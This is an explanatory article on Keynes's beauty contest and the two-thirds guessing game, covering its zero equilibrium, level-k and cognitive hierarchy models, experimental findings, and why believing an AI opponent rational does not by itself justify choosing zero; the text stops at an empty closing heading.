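# Do people play equilibrium strategies against an AI they believe to be rational?

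## The beauty contest and its equilibrium

In game theory, a beauty contest is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction (usually two thirds) of the average wins a prize. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A reader's own taste was of little use, because each reader had to predict what the others would pick while the others were trying to do the same.

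Economists like the number version because it lets them measure people's guesses about what others are thinking. It works equally well when the other players are machines. Game theory's only prediction for the game is that everyone chooses zero. Whether believing that an AI opponent is perfectly rational is enough to justify choosing zero is a separate question from whether people who believe this do choose it, and both depend on how the prediction is derived.

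Alain Ledoux devised the number version in 1981 to break a tie among about 4,000 readers of his French magazine *Jeux et Stratégie*, who had finished level in a series of puzzles. He asked each of them for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. The economist Hervé Moulin later used the game as a textbook example. Rosemarie Nagel encountered it as a classroom demonstration and went on to run it in laboratory experiments. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) explains why the fraction should not be one, as it is in effect in Keynes's competition. If the target is the average itself, any number works as long as everyone picks it, so the choices don't show how far anyone has reasoned. A fraction below one gives each player a reason to choose a lower number than the others.

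### The rules and one round

Each player writes down a number without seeing what the others have written. Game theorists call this simultaneous choice, even if the players write at different times. The organiser then calculates the target, which is two thirds of the average number. The player closest to the target wins a fixed prize, which is the same however low or high the winning number is. Players who tie split the prize, and everyone else gets nothing.

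Suppose that five players choose 5, 15, 20, 40 and 50, a set of numbers that Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, use as an illustration. The average is 26 and the target 17.3. The player at 15 misses it by 2.3 and the player at 20 by 2.7, so 15 wins. (Hahn and colleagues set the fraction at three quarters, which moves the target to 19.5 and hands the prize to 20.)

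Suppose the player who chose 40 could see the other four numbers and choose again. Anything between about 12.3 and 15 would win outright, and 13.8 would hit the target exactly. Any of these numbers is a best response, meaning a choice that pays the most given what a player believes the others will do. But if that player moved to 13.8, the player at 15 would lose the prize and want to go a little below 13.8, and the adjustments would continue. The five original numbers are far from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which the adjustments stop because no player would gain by changing only their own number.

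### From 67 down to zero

One way to find the equilibrium is to rule out numbers that make no sense to choose. Even if every player chose 100, the target would be 66.7, so a player has no reason to choose a number above 66.7, whatever the others do.

Choosing 80 is weakly dominated by choosing 66.7, because it never does better and sometimes does worse. With three players, if two choose 75 and the third chooses 80, the target is 51.1 and the third player loses, but would have won with 66.7. If the other two choose 100, both 80 and 66.7 win, and if they choose 10, both lose. López (2001) points out in *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games* that no number in the game does worse than some alternative in every case, so no choice is strictly dominated.

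A player can make this first cut from the rules alone, but the next requires a belief about the other players. If they are all sensible enough to choose 66.7 or less, the target cannot exceed two thirds of that, so the player can also rule out everything above 44.4. If all of them have reasoned this far, the ceiling drops to 29.6, and repeating the argument lowers it to 19.8 and then 13.2. After k steps the ceiling is 100 × (2/3)^k, which falls below 1 at the twelfth step and reaches zero only in the limit, so zero is the only number that is never eliminated. Each further cut requires another layer of belief (that the others are rational, that they believe the others are, and so on).

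Nagel also gives a shorter proof that doesn't use the layers. If anyone chooses a positive number, two thirds of the average must be below the highest number chosen. The player who chose that highest number could improve their chance of winning by going lower, so this is not an equilibrium. That leaves only the case where everyone chooses zero, which is an equilibrium because no player gains by choosing another number. For example, if four players choose zero and a fifth chooses 10, the average is 2 and the target is about 1.3, so the fifth player loses the share of the prize they would have won by choosing zero.

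Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, illustrate the same logic with a story about resorts. A long, thin country has its natural attractions at the northern tip. Several developers each choose a spot on the coast, and the government then builds an airport at the average of all the locations, including the attractions. The developer nearest the airport earns a bonus. With four developers and two attractions, the airport is two thirds of the developers' average distance from the tip. Every developer wants to be a little further north than the rest, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to build at the tip.

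The equilibrium is no longer unique if players may choose only whole numbers. If five players all choose 1 and one of them switches to 0, the average falls to 0.8 and the target to 0.53, which is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the player who switched loses. López shows that when the target is two thirds of the average, everyone choosing the whole number x is an equilibrium if x is at most 1.5 − 2/N, where N is the number of players. With four or more players, then, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing 0. The difference is slight in practice, but it means that an entry of 1 in a whole-number contest can be as much an equilibrium choice as an entry of 0.

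### One's own number, and the case of two players

A player who expects the others to average 50 might simply answer 33.3, two thirds of 50. That is slightly too high, because the player's own number enters the average and drags it down. Let n be the number of players, m the mean of the others and x the player's own choice. To hit the target exactly, x must equal two thirds of the average of all n numbers:

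x = (2/3) × ((n − 1)m + x) / n

Solving for x gives

x = 2(n − 1)m / (3n − 2)

*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) uses this formula for groups of eight, where the best response to a mean of 50 among the other seven players is 31.8. For the same mean among the others, the best response is 28.6 with three players and 32.6 with sixteen. With thousands of players, the correction is negligible. Nagel's groups had 15 to 18 members, and she saw no sign that anyone tried to compute it.

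With only two players, the average lies halfway between their numbers and the target lies below it, so the lower number is always closer to the target. If one player chooses 0 and the other chooses 60, the target is 20, which the first player misses by 20 and the second by 40. A player who chooses zero can tie with another zero but cannot lose. Zero is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than any other number and, compared with each of them, sometimes does better. A player who sees this can choose zero without considering how intelligent the opponent is.

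Zero is no longer guaranteed to win when a third player joins. If the players choose 0, 30 and 60, the target is still 20, and 30 wins. With three or more players, someone can choose a number between zero and the highest number that is closer to the target than zero is, so whether zero is a good choice depends on whether someone will.

### What people choose

Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 participants in four sessions, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round. In the first round nobody chose zero, and only 6 percent chose numbers below 10. Another 10 percent chose numbers above 67, even though two thirds of the average can never be that high. The mean was 36.73, so a player needed roughly 25 to win. Choices clustered around 33 and 22, as if many players had started from 50, the middle of the scale, and taken two thirds once or twice.

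Other experiments have produced similar results. Ho and colleagues used fractions of 0.7 and 0.9 in groups of three and seven, and Agranov and colleagues list a first-round mean of 38.9 for the groups of seven. ChessBase's article *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* gives a target of 24.49 for Nagel's first round and 24.13 for a game played over the Internet.

In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* each invited their readers to play the beauty contest. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the roughly 7,900 entries with laboratory results.

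| Contest | Entries | Average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, four sessions pooled (Nagel) | 67 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 12.6 |

Readers had one to two weeks to think and could win two business-class return tickets across the Atlantic in the British contest, or several hundred dollars in the others. Entries again peaked at 33 and 22, with a third peak at the equilibrium, which hardly anyone in the student sessions had chosen. The experiments were loosely controlled, since readers chose whether to enter, could consult each other and in some cases colluded. The *Financial Times* also explained the rules with an example in which 20 won, and Nagel and colleagues suspect that this pushed entries down. Even in that contest, the target was nearly 13, so a reader who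 sent in zero had no chance of winning the tickets.

Players choose lower numbers when they repeat the game. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the choices after each one. Session means started between 33 and 40 and ended between 3 and 17, although only one player in the two-thirds sessions had gone below 1 by the last round. Nagel found little support for the idea that people reasoned further with practice. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average throughout. Most players seem to have adjusted in whichever direction the last result suggested, and the numbers fell because each round started from a lower average than the one before.

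Few people begin at zero. They may not have worked out the equilibrium, or they may have worked it out but doubt that the others have. In a large group, both explanations predict a positive number, so choices alone can't distinguish them. In the two-player game they can, because doubt about the opponent is no reason to avoid zero. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority still did not choose zero, even in a sophisticated group of participants. A companion paper, *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007), reports that 13 of 132 first-year students, just under 10 percent, chose zero in their first two-player round, while 28 chose numbers above 50.

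The stakes in those pairs were small, about the price of a coffee per round, and none of the students had studied game theory. But economists at conferences, who understood dominance, also chose numbers well above zero when they first played the two-player version. So a good part of the positive numbers in larger groups must also come from players failing to see the solution. Telling a player who hasn't seen it that the opponent is perfectly rational would not, on its own, lead that player to choose zero.

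Some people who choose a number above zero know the equilibrium. Grosskopf and Nagel cite an analysis of the comments that newspaper readers sent in with their entries. Almost half of those who commented had identified zero as the equilibrium, but 80 percent of these chose another number because they expected other readers to miss it. Most of them still overestimated the other readers and chose a number below 10, which was too low to win.

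In the two-player game, how much students learned over ten rounds depended heavily on the feedback they got. By the end, 25 of the 34 who saw their partner's number after each round were choosing zero, compared with 12 of the 46 who learned only whether they had won and 13 of the 52 who got no feedback. Most of the players with full feedback then raised their numbers when they moved to a larger group, which fits the idea that they now understood the two-player game and doubted the newcomers. But doubt can't explain what happened when Grosskopf and Nagel ran the games in the opposite order. Players who moved from a large group to the two-player game also raised their numbers, which no belief about a partner can justify, because the lower number always wins in that game.

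## How a player's view of the others sets the number chosen

First-round averages in the beauty contest are so far above zero, the equilibrium choice, that economists have looked for other explanations of what players expect from each other. The best-known explanations sort players by their steps of reasoning, and what each player expects from the others depends on how many steps that player takes.

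### The level-k model

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the level-k model in the mid-1990s to explain experiments with small matrix games, and Nagel applied the same idea to the beauty contest. The model starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player does the same but believes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on for higher levels.

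Nagel put level 0 at 50, which is both the average of numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 and an obvious number to pick. If the winning fraction is p, a level-k player in a large group chooses

50 × p^k

With p at two thirds, levels 0 to 4 choose 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9. The sequence approaches zero without reaching it.

The steps resemble the elimination argument for the equilibrium, but that argument starts from 100 and requires no belief about what an unthinking player would do. Nagel could distinguish a start at 100 from a start at 50 in sessions where the target was four thirds of the average. A player who started from 100 would stay there, because four thirds of 100 is above the highest number allowed. Starting from 50 leads to 66.7 after one step and 88.9 after two, and the median choice was 66.

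Nagel sorted the choices in her two-thirds sessions by drawing a band around each step. As Agranov and colleagues tabulate her data, 7.5 percent of players chose a number from 45 to 50 (level 0), 26 percent from 30 to 37 (level 1), 24 percent from 20 to 25 (level 2) and 2 percent from 13 to 16 (level 3). The four bands cover about a quarter of the whole numbers on the scale but contain nearly 60 percent of the choices, far more than would be expected by chance. About two players in five fit none of these levels.

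### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 2. This is odd for a careful thinker, who could just as well imagine that some of the others are at level 1 and some aren't thinking at all. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) instead has each player best-respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.

The model needs to specify how many players there are at each level. Camerer and colleagues assume that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer and fewer players go on to the next one. If the number of level-k players is τ/k times the number at level k − 1, the shares follow a Poisson distribution:

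f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps in the population. The model also specifies what each player believes. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of all the lower levels but overlooks everyone at level k or above. The share that this player assigns to a lower level h is therefore

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Suppose that τ is 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues recommend for predicting play in new games. A level-1 player assumes that all the others are at level 0 and chooses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player assumes that the others are all at levels 0 and 1. The true shares of those levels are 22.3 and 33.5 percent, which become 40 and 60 percent when scaled to total 100. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player expects 27.6 percent of the others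 at level 0, 41.4 percent at level 1 and 31.0 percent at level 2, which gives an average of 35.9 and a choice of 23.9.

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Choice, level-k model | Choice, cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

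Choices barely change above level 3, because fewer than 7 percent of players are at those levels and counting them has little effect on the expected average. The choices settle at about 22.3, which is also the winning number because the average of the whole population is 33.5. The most sophisticated player in this model doesn't choose zero and would lose by doing so.

In the level-k model, by contrast, a player's beliefs about the others become less accurate as the player's level rises. In the population shown in the table, a level-2 player would almost hit the target, a level-3 player would miss it by more than 7, and a level-4 player would miss by even more.

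When τ is very large, the cognitive hierarchy model and the level-k model make nearly the same predictions. Players at level k − 1 outnumber those at level k − 2 by τ to k − 1, so a player at level k puts nearly all the weight on the level directly below, and the choices follow the level-k sequence down towards zero. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a very sophisticated player chooses a number near zero only if the other players are very sophisticated too.

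Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps of reasoning players take, for 24 beauty contests and found a median of 1.61. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The game theorists' average choice was 19.1, so even in that group the best number to choose was two-thirds of that, or about 12.7. In a version of the game with its equilibrium at 72, raising the prize from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled τ.

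Camerer and colleagues picked τ in each case to match the average choice, so that match is not evidence for the model. The spread of the choices is a fairer test, and the predicted and actual spreads have a correlation of 0.72 across the 24 contests. The model does worse at predicting the most common choice, which was 0 among the game theorists and 1 among the newspaper readers, compared with 16 and 24 in the fitted model. Some real people evidently reason their way to zero in a large group, which nobody in the model does.

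The model has the opposite problem in the two-player game. It predicts that everyone from level 1 up will choose zero, which is 78 percent of players at τ = 1.5. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the actual share is much lower.

### Opponents who reason further than the player

In both models, players believe they are the most sophisticated person in the game. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill, and by arguing that people don't always know the limits of their own reasoning. The assumption may be close to the truth for strangers in a laboratory, but it makes little sense for someone who knows they are playing against a strong AI. A level-2 player following the level-k rule would have to assume that the AI was at level 1 and would choose 33.

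Levin and Zhang (2017), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, go part of the way by letting a player believe that the opponent may be equally sophisticated. To see what this does in a large beauty contest, suppose a player thinks that half of the others are at level 1 and that the other half will reason exactly as the player does and reach the same number x. Then

x = (2/3) × (0.5 × 33.3 + 0.5x)

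and x is 16.7. If the player thinks that all the others are equals, the equation becomes x = (2/3)x, and only zero solves it. Levin and Zhang report that a simple version of their model often explains the data better than level-k or equilibrium does, in experiments from four published papers. When Camerer and colleagues let players in their own model recognise others at the same level, the fit got worse in the five data sets they tried. Neither change allows for an opponent who is actually better.

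Agranov and colleagues needed a prediction for that case because they were going to tell undergraduates that their opponents were economics graduate students trained in such games. They assumed that a player who meets someone more sophisticated places that person exactly one level above the player's own. For example, a level-2 player would choose 22 against fellow undergraduates. Against the graduate students, this player expects level-3 choices of about 14 and responds with 9.5. By the same reasoning, a level-1 player drops from 33 to 14, while a level-0 player doesn't react.

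This takes level-2 players two steps past the level that was supposed to be their limit. Agranov and colleagues answer that these players aren't doing anything new, because once they assume that their opponents will go one step below 22, they only have to best-respond once more. They also acknowledge that the gap of one level, much like the assumption that level 0 averages 50, serves to give the model a definite number. That number depends heavily on the gap. If level-2 players placed their opponents two levels above themselves, they would choose 6.6, and with a gap of ten levels they would choose a number below 1. Whatever the size of the gap, choices fall as opponents become more sophisticated. Agranov and colleagues show that this holds in any model where players best-respond to their beliefs and expect more sophisticated opponents to choose lower numbers.

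*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) distinguishes a player's reasoning limit, which is how far they can reason, from their observed level, which is the depth of reasoning their choice reflects.

The reasoning limit comes from weighing costs and benefits. Each further step k has a cost c(k), which reflects the player's ability in that particular game, and a value v(k), which depends on how much is at stake. The player keeps going as long as the next step is worth its cost. The limit K is therefore the smallest k for which

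c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

The player looks only one step ahead, because nobody can judge the value of thoughts they haven't had yet. Alaoui and Penta don't suppose that people consciously make this calculation, only that they reason as if they did. The opponent's identity doesn't affect it, because understanding that 22 is the best reply to 33 is equally hard against any opponent.

The opponent matters when the player turns this understanding into a choice. The player forms a belief about the opponent's limit, but can't picture the opponent doing more than K − 1 steps, because following a longer chain would take more steps than the player can manage. In the simplest case, where the player thinks that both sides agree about who can reason how far, the result is

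observed level = the smaller of K and (the opponent's believed limit + 1)

Alaoui and Penta use a two-player game in which each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if the two numbers are the same, each player gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20, so level 1 names 19, level 2 names 18, and so on. A player with a limit of 4 names 18, the level-2 choice, against an opponent who seems able to manage only one step. The same player names 16 against an opponent who seems able to manage three steps, and still 16 against one who seems able to manage nine. In the beauty contest, this player would choose 22.2 against the weakest of these opponents and 9.9 against the other two.

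A person who believes that an AI reasons further than they do will choose a number at the limit of their own reasoning, and will choose the same number against an AI they believe to be better still. Their number therefore measures how far they can reason and contains very little information about the AI.

In a beauty contest, the effect of a bigger prize depends on which player seems stronger. Against a stronger opponent, a bigger prize for the player can lower the number chosen, because it gives the player a reason to think further. A bigger prize for the opponent has no effect, because the player already expected the opponent to think further than the player could. Against a weaker opponent, only a change in the opponent's incentives affects the choice, because the player can already think further than the opponent is expected to.

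The theory can also account for players who reason all the way to zero, because each step need not take more effort than the last. In the beauty contest, the first few steps may be hard, but a player who notices that each one just multiplies by two thirds can continue with no further effort, and the limit on the number of steps jumps from three or four to infinity. A larger prize could lead a player to reason far enough to notice this pattern.

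The two approaches differ on what a player who chooses 22 against ordinary opponents will do against a strong AI. According to Agranov and colleagues, the player drops to 9.5. According to Alaoui and Penta, the player will go lower if they could reason further but expected the others to stop at 33, and will stay at 22 if that was as far as they could reason.

### Whether a low level is a limit or a belief

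We can't tell from the choice of 22 which of these players made it. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, distinguish them by giving people a tutorial between two games. Players first choose in the ordinary way. The tutorial then teaches them about best responses, repeated reasoning and the game's solution, but not about how people usually play. Finally, they choose again, against people who haven't had the tutorial. Players whose first choice rested only on a low opinion of their opponents have no reason to change it. Players who move to a higher level must have lacked something the tutorial taught them.

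Two experiments with a total of 180 students in Barcelona used the game with numbers from 11 to 20. For a large fraction of the students, the limit on their own reasoning held them back when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated. The method assumes that the tutorial did not lead students to think more highly of opponents who had not taken it. That may not always be true, since a student who has just come to find the game obvious could easily start to think others find it obvious too.

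Jin (2021), in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, reached a similar result without teaching anyone. Participants played ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in the ring. They played one version where everyone chose simultaneously and another where they chose in turn. Responding as a given level should takes one more step of reasoning in the sequential version, so players who were already at their limit fail. More than half of the players at levels 2 and 3 failed. Scores on a short test of cognitive ability supported the split between players who had reached their limit and those who hadn't.

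Both explanations therefore apply to many people. If Alaoui and Penta are right about how limits on reasoning work, telling a group that their opponent is a very strong reasoner should lower the numbers that some members choose but not others', even if everyone believes it.

The finding that people reason further for higher stakes is similarly ambiguous, because they may be thinking harder themselves or expecting the others to think harder. To separate the two, Alaoui and Penta raised the prize for one player only and matched that player with a choice someone else had already made in a low-stakes game against another low-stakes player. Nothing about the opponent had changed, so any change in the player's choice had to come from the player's own reasoning. They compared this with games where the stakes rose for both sides and found that a significant fraction of people take the other side's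 incentives into account.

A player's choice may also fit some level even though the player wasn't reasoning in levels. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns a player more in any single round. One player may plan to defect throughout because they think opponents pick their strategies at random, which is a level-1 belief. Another may have the same plan because they expect opponents to defect, which is a level-2 belief. A third may be confused or copying someone. Gill and Rosokha therefore asked 394 students for their beliefs as well as their strategies. For a substantial fraction of the students, beliefs and strategies together fitted level 1 or level 2, and those who did better on a test of abstract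 reasoning were more likely to be at level 2.

The beauty contest is easier to read, because each level has its own number. But a player can also arrive at 33 by guessing.

### What level 0 does, and who believes in it

Every number in both models depends on an assumption about what level 0 does. Camerer and colleagues call uniform random choice a placeholder, and they use it partly because their statistical method breaks down if anyone makes a choice to which the model gives zero probability. Level 0 also has two roles in the models. It describes any real players who don't think strategically, and it describes the unthinking player whom everyone else has in mind. Even if all the real players reasoned at least one step, the belief in level 0 would still set their numbers.

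*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied both roles through the messages players wrote to each other. It used a method that Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski published in 2014, in which players form teams of two and share their winnings. Each player suggests a number and sends one message to persuade the partner before seeing the partner's message. Both then submit a final number, and the computer picks one of the two. The message is a player's only way to influence the partner, so players have a reason to explain their reasoning properly. Research assistants read the messages and noted how many steps of reasoning each contained and where the reasoning began.

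Of the 72 University of Virginia students who took part, 35 wrote something that revealed the number they expected an unthinking player to choose. These numbers averaged 57.6, close to the 55.3 in the original experiment, and both averages were significantly above 50. Only 13 of the 35 students started from exactly 50. Wang and colleagues think, as Burchardi and Penczynski did, that the fraction two thirds may raise people's starting point. A player who starts from 57.6 gets to 38.4 after one step and 25.6 after two, so classifying players by the numbers 33 and 22, which assume a start of 50, will put some of them at the wrong level.

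Eleven students showed no strategic reasoning. The numbers they suggested averaged 49.8 and were spread so widely that they could have been random. As in the original experiment, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these numbers and what the other students expected of unthinking players. This supports the usual treatment of level 0 in the beauty contest, although with only eleven players they could easily have missed a real difference.

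The messages also show how hard it is to assign a level to a player. For each student, the research assistants recorded the lowest level that fitted the message and the highest level that fitted both the message and the suggested number. The two levels matched for only 28 of the 72 students.

The usual assumption about level 0 failed in another game. Wang and colleagues had the same students play a version of the 11–20 game with the numbers in a row of boxes, from 19 on the left down to 11, then 20 at the far right. The bonus goes to a player who picks the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. If level 0 takes 20, level 1 should take 11, level 2 should take 12, and 19 comes up only at level 9, though hardly anyone reasons nine steps. Yet 47 of the 72 students suggested 19 or 20, the same pattern as in earlier experiments.

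The 31 students whose messages showed no strategic reasoning did not behave as the model predicts. Only 12 of them suggested 20, and eight suggested 19. The other students expected unthinking players to choose 20 about 70 percent of the time, so in this game they were wrong about level 0 as well. The best response to what the unthinking players actually suggested is 19, which makes 19 a level-1 choice. The same choice can be level 1 or level 9 depending on what the researcher assumes about unthinking players. Many of the students may not have been reasoning in levels, since 34 of the 47 who suggested 19 or 20 mentioned wanting a safe payoff.

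### Whether people keep their level from game to game

A person's level doesn't seem to be a lasting trait that a researcher can measure in one game and use to predict their level in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with two families of games and found no correlation between people's levels in one and in the other. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the second.

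Wang and colleagues suspect that some of this instability comes from inferring players' levels from their choices. When they inferred levels this way, the correlation between the beauty contest and the game with boxes was −0.02. When they inferred levels from players' messages instead, it was 0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether they used the lowest or highest level that fitted the message. Those correlations are weak and fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

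A stronger reply is that there was never much reason to expect a person's level to be stable across games. In Alaoui and Penta's theory, the effort each step of reasoning takes depends on the game as well as the player, and nobody would expect a person to think equally far ahead in chess and in the 11–20 game. They compare levels only between games that call for the same chain of reasoning and differ in their payoffs. This protects the theory from Georganas and colleagues' result, but it also means that measuring a person's level in one game does little to predict how they will play a different one.

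Averages over many people are more consistent across games. When Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games, including matrix games and decisions about entering a market, the median was 1.55 and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. That range is some help in predicting the average of a crowd, but much less in predicting how far a single opponent will reason.

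## Why believing an opponent rational is not enough for zero

In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players choose positive numbers because they expect their opponents to stop reasoning at some point. Even someone who hears that the opponents are "fully rational" AIs may have a reason to choose a positive number. People can mean different things by "fully rational", and zero is a good choice under only some of those meanings.

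### What "fully rational" could mean

In the weakest sense, a rational AI is one that avoids dominated choices. In a large group, a person who believes this can conclude only that the AI will choose 66.7 or less. If everyone else avoids dominated choices too, the target can lie anywhere from 0 to 44.4, and the person can justify choosing any number in that range. A person who thought every number from 0 to 66.7 equally likely would expect an average of 33.3 and choose 22.2, the same number a level-2 player would choose.

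"Fully rational" may also mean that the AI makes the equilibrium choice regardless of who its opponents are. A program that always answers zero would qualify, but it wouldn't necessarily be good at the game. In Nagel's first round, where the target was about 25, it would have lost to every student who chose 22 or 33.

An adaptive player predicts what its actual opponents will do and chooses the best response. This is closest to what economists usually mean by rationality, which is doing the best one can given one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that games need no special concept of rationality because other people's acts are just more facts about an uncertain world. An adaptive AI that expects people to play as they did in Nagel's laboratory will not choose zero. To predict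 its number, a person has to know what it expects the other players to do.

If one person plays one AI, these differences don't matter, because the lower number always wins. They start to matter with three players.

### One person and seven AIs

If a person plays against seven AIs that all choose zero, the equilibrium number, the person should also choose zero and take an eighth of the prize, because any positive number would lose.

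Now suppose that the seven are adaptive players, and that each expects the others to average about 35, roughly what people choose in a first round. The best response to that in a group of eight is 22. The person who foresees seven choices of 22 can use the same formula:

x = (2 × 7 × 22) / (3 × 8 − 2) = 14

The eight numbers then add up to 168, so the average is 21 and the target is 14. The person doesn't have to be this precise, because any number above 4.4 and below 22 would win. Choosing zero would put the target at 12.8, which is closer to 22 than to zero, so a person who chose zero because they believed the AIs were rational would lose to all seven of them.

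These AIs are rational but misinformed, since each expected ordinary people and mostly met other AIs. Suppose instead that they know who is in the group and still expect the person to choose 35. Each AI then needs a number x that will be the target when all seven choose it:

x = (2/3) × (7x + 35) / 8

The AIs should therefore choose 7. A person who foresees this should choose 4.5, AIs that foresee the 4.5 should choose 0.9, and so on towards zero. The AIs work out best responses equally well in every version of the example, and their numbers fall only because they expect the other players to reason further ahead.

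In a mixed group, the person also has to think about the other people. If six other people average 37 and a single AI chooses zero, the best number is 20.2, compared with 23.5 if a seventh person at 37 replaced the AI. Even with six AIs at zero and only one other person at 37, the best number is 3.4. A person who chose 3.4 would win the whole prize, whereas a person who chose zero would share it with the six AIs.

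Treating a lower number as a more rational one is therefore misleading. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) ranks guesses by level of rationality, from random guessing up to zero. On that scale, the person who chose 14 against seven AIs that each chose 22 would rank below someone who chose zero and lost.

### The ladder of beliefs

The elimination argument from 66.7 down to zero shows which beliefs would justify choosing zero. Suppose for now that a rational player never makes a weakly dominated choice. Each further belief about the others' rationality then multiplies the highest number a player can justify by two thirds.

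| What a rational player in a large group believes | Highest defensible number |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about the others | 66.7 |
| The others are rational | 44.4 |
| The others also believe that everyone is rational | 29.6 |
| The others also believe that everyone believes this | 19.8 |
| Eleven layers of such beliefs | 0.8 |
| Common belief in rationality (every layer, without end) | 0 |

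A player who believes only that the others are rational may still choose a very low number, but doesn't have to go below 44.4.

To get from 44.4 to 29.6, a person has to believe that the AI thinks the other players, including that person, are rational. Someone can be certain that the AI reasons perfectly and also be certain that it considers people irrational. If the AI expects people to pick numbers at random, it will choose 33, and a person who knows this and faces a large group of such AIs should choose 22.

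A very capable AI may even be less likely to hold the belief that choosing zero requires. In ordinary first rounds, some people choose numbers above 67 and hardly anyone chooses zero. An AI with good information about human play would know this and would not believe that everyone in a group that includes people is rational. The more a person thinks the AI knows about people, the less reason they have to expect it to choose zero in such a group.

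### Why other games have no such ladder

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what players can conclude from each other's rationality alone. They call a choice rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and everything that belief treats as possible is itself a best response to something the others might believe, and so on without end. Bernheim argues that rationality alone gives a player no grounds for rejecting a rationalizable choice, whether or not it belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

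In the beauty contest, a player in a large group can justify choosing 22 by expecting the others to average 33. The others would choose 33 if they expected an average of 50, and 50 if they expected 75. But they would choose 75 only if they expected an average of 112.5, and the highest allowed choice is 100. Each step back multiplies the number by 1.5, so any positive choice eventually requires someone to expect an average above 100, and only zero can be justified at every step.

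In a coordination game, where players do well by making matching choices, two players can fail to match even if each is completely confident that the other is rational. Bernheim borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand. New Yorkers tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. If a New Yorker has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, the New Yorker may go to the Empire State Building while the tourist goes to Grand Central. Each has made a best response to a sensible belief about where the other would go. A person and an AI with different ideas of the obvious choice could fail to coordinate in the same way.

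In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match and Bob wins if they differ. Ann can justify showing heads if she expects Bob to show heads. Bob would show heads if he expected Ann to show tails. Ann would show tails if she expected Bob to show tails, and Bob would show tails if he expected Ann to show heads. This leads back to Ann showing heads, so the reasoning can repeat forever. The only equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly, but common belief in rationality doesn't rule out either side of the coin, so telling Ann that Bob is a perfectly rational machine doesn't help her choose.

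Rational players therefore won't necessarily choose an equilibrium, even when it is the only one. Bernheim gives another example, in which each player has four options and the only equilibrium is for both to take their second. Each player can also justify the first and third options through a circular chain of beliefs. If both stick to those two options and are equally good at guessing what the other will do, each can expect a payoff of 3.5, compared with 3 in the equilibrium, so they might prefer to avoid the equilibrium.

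### Knowing what the others expect

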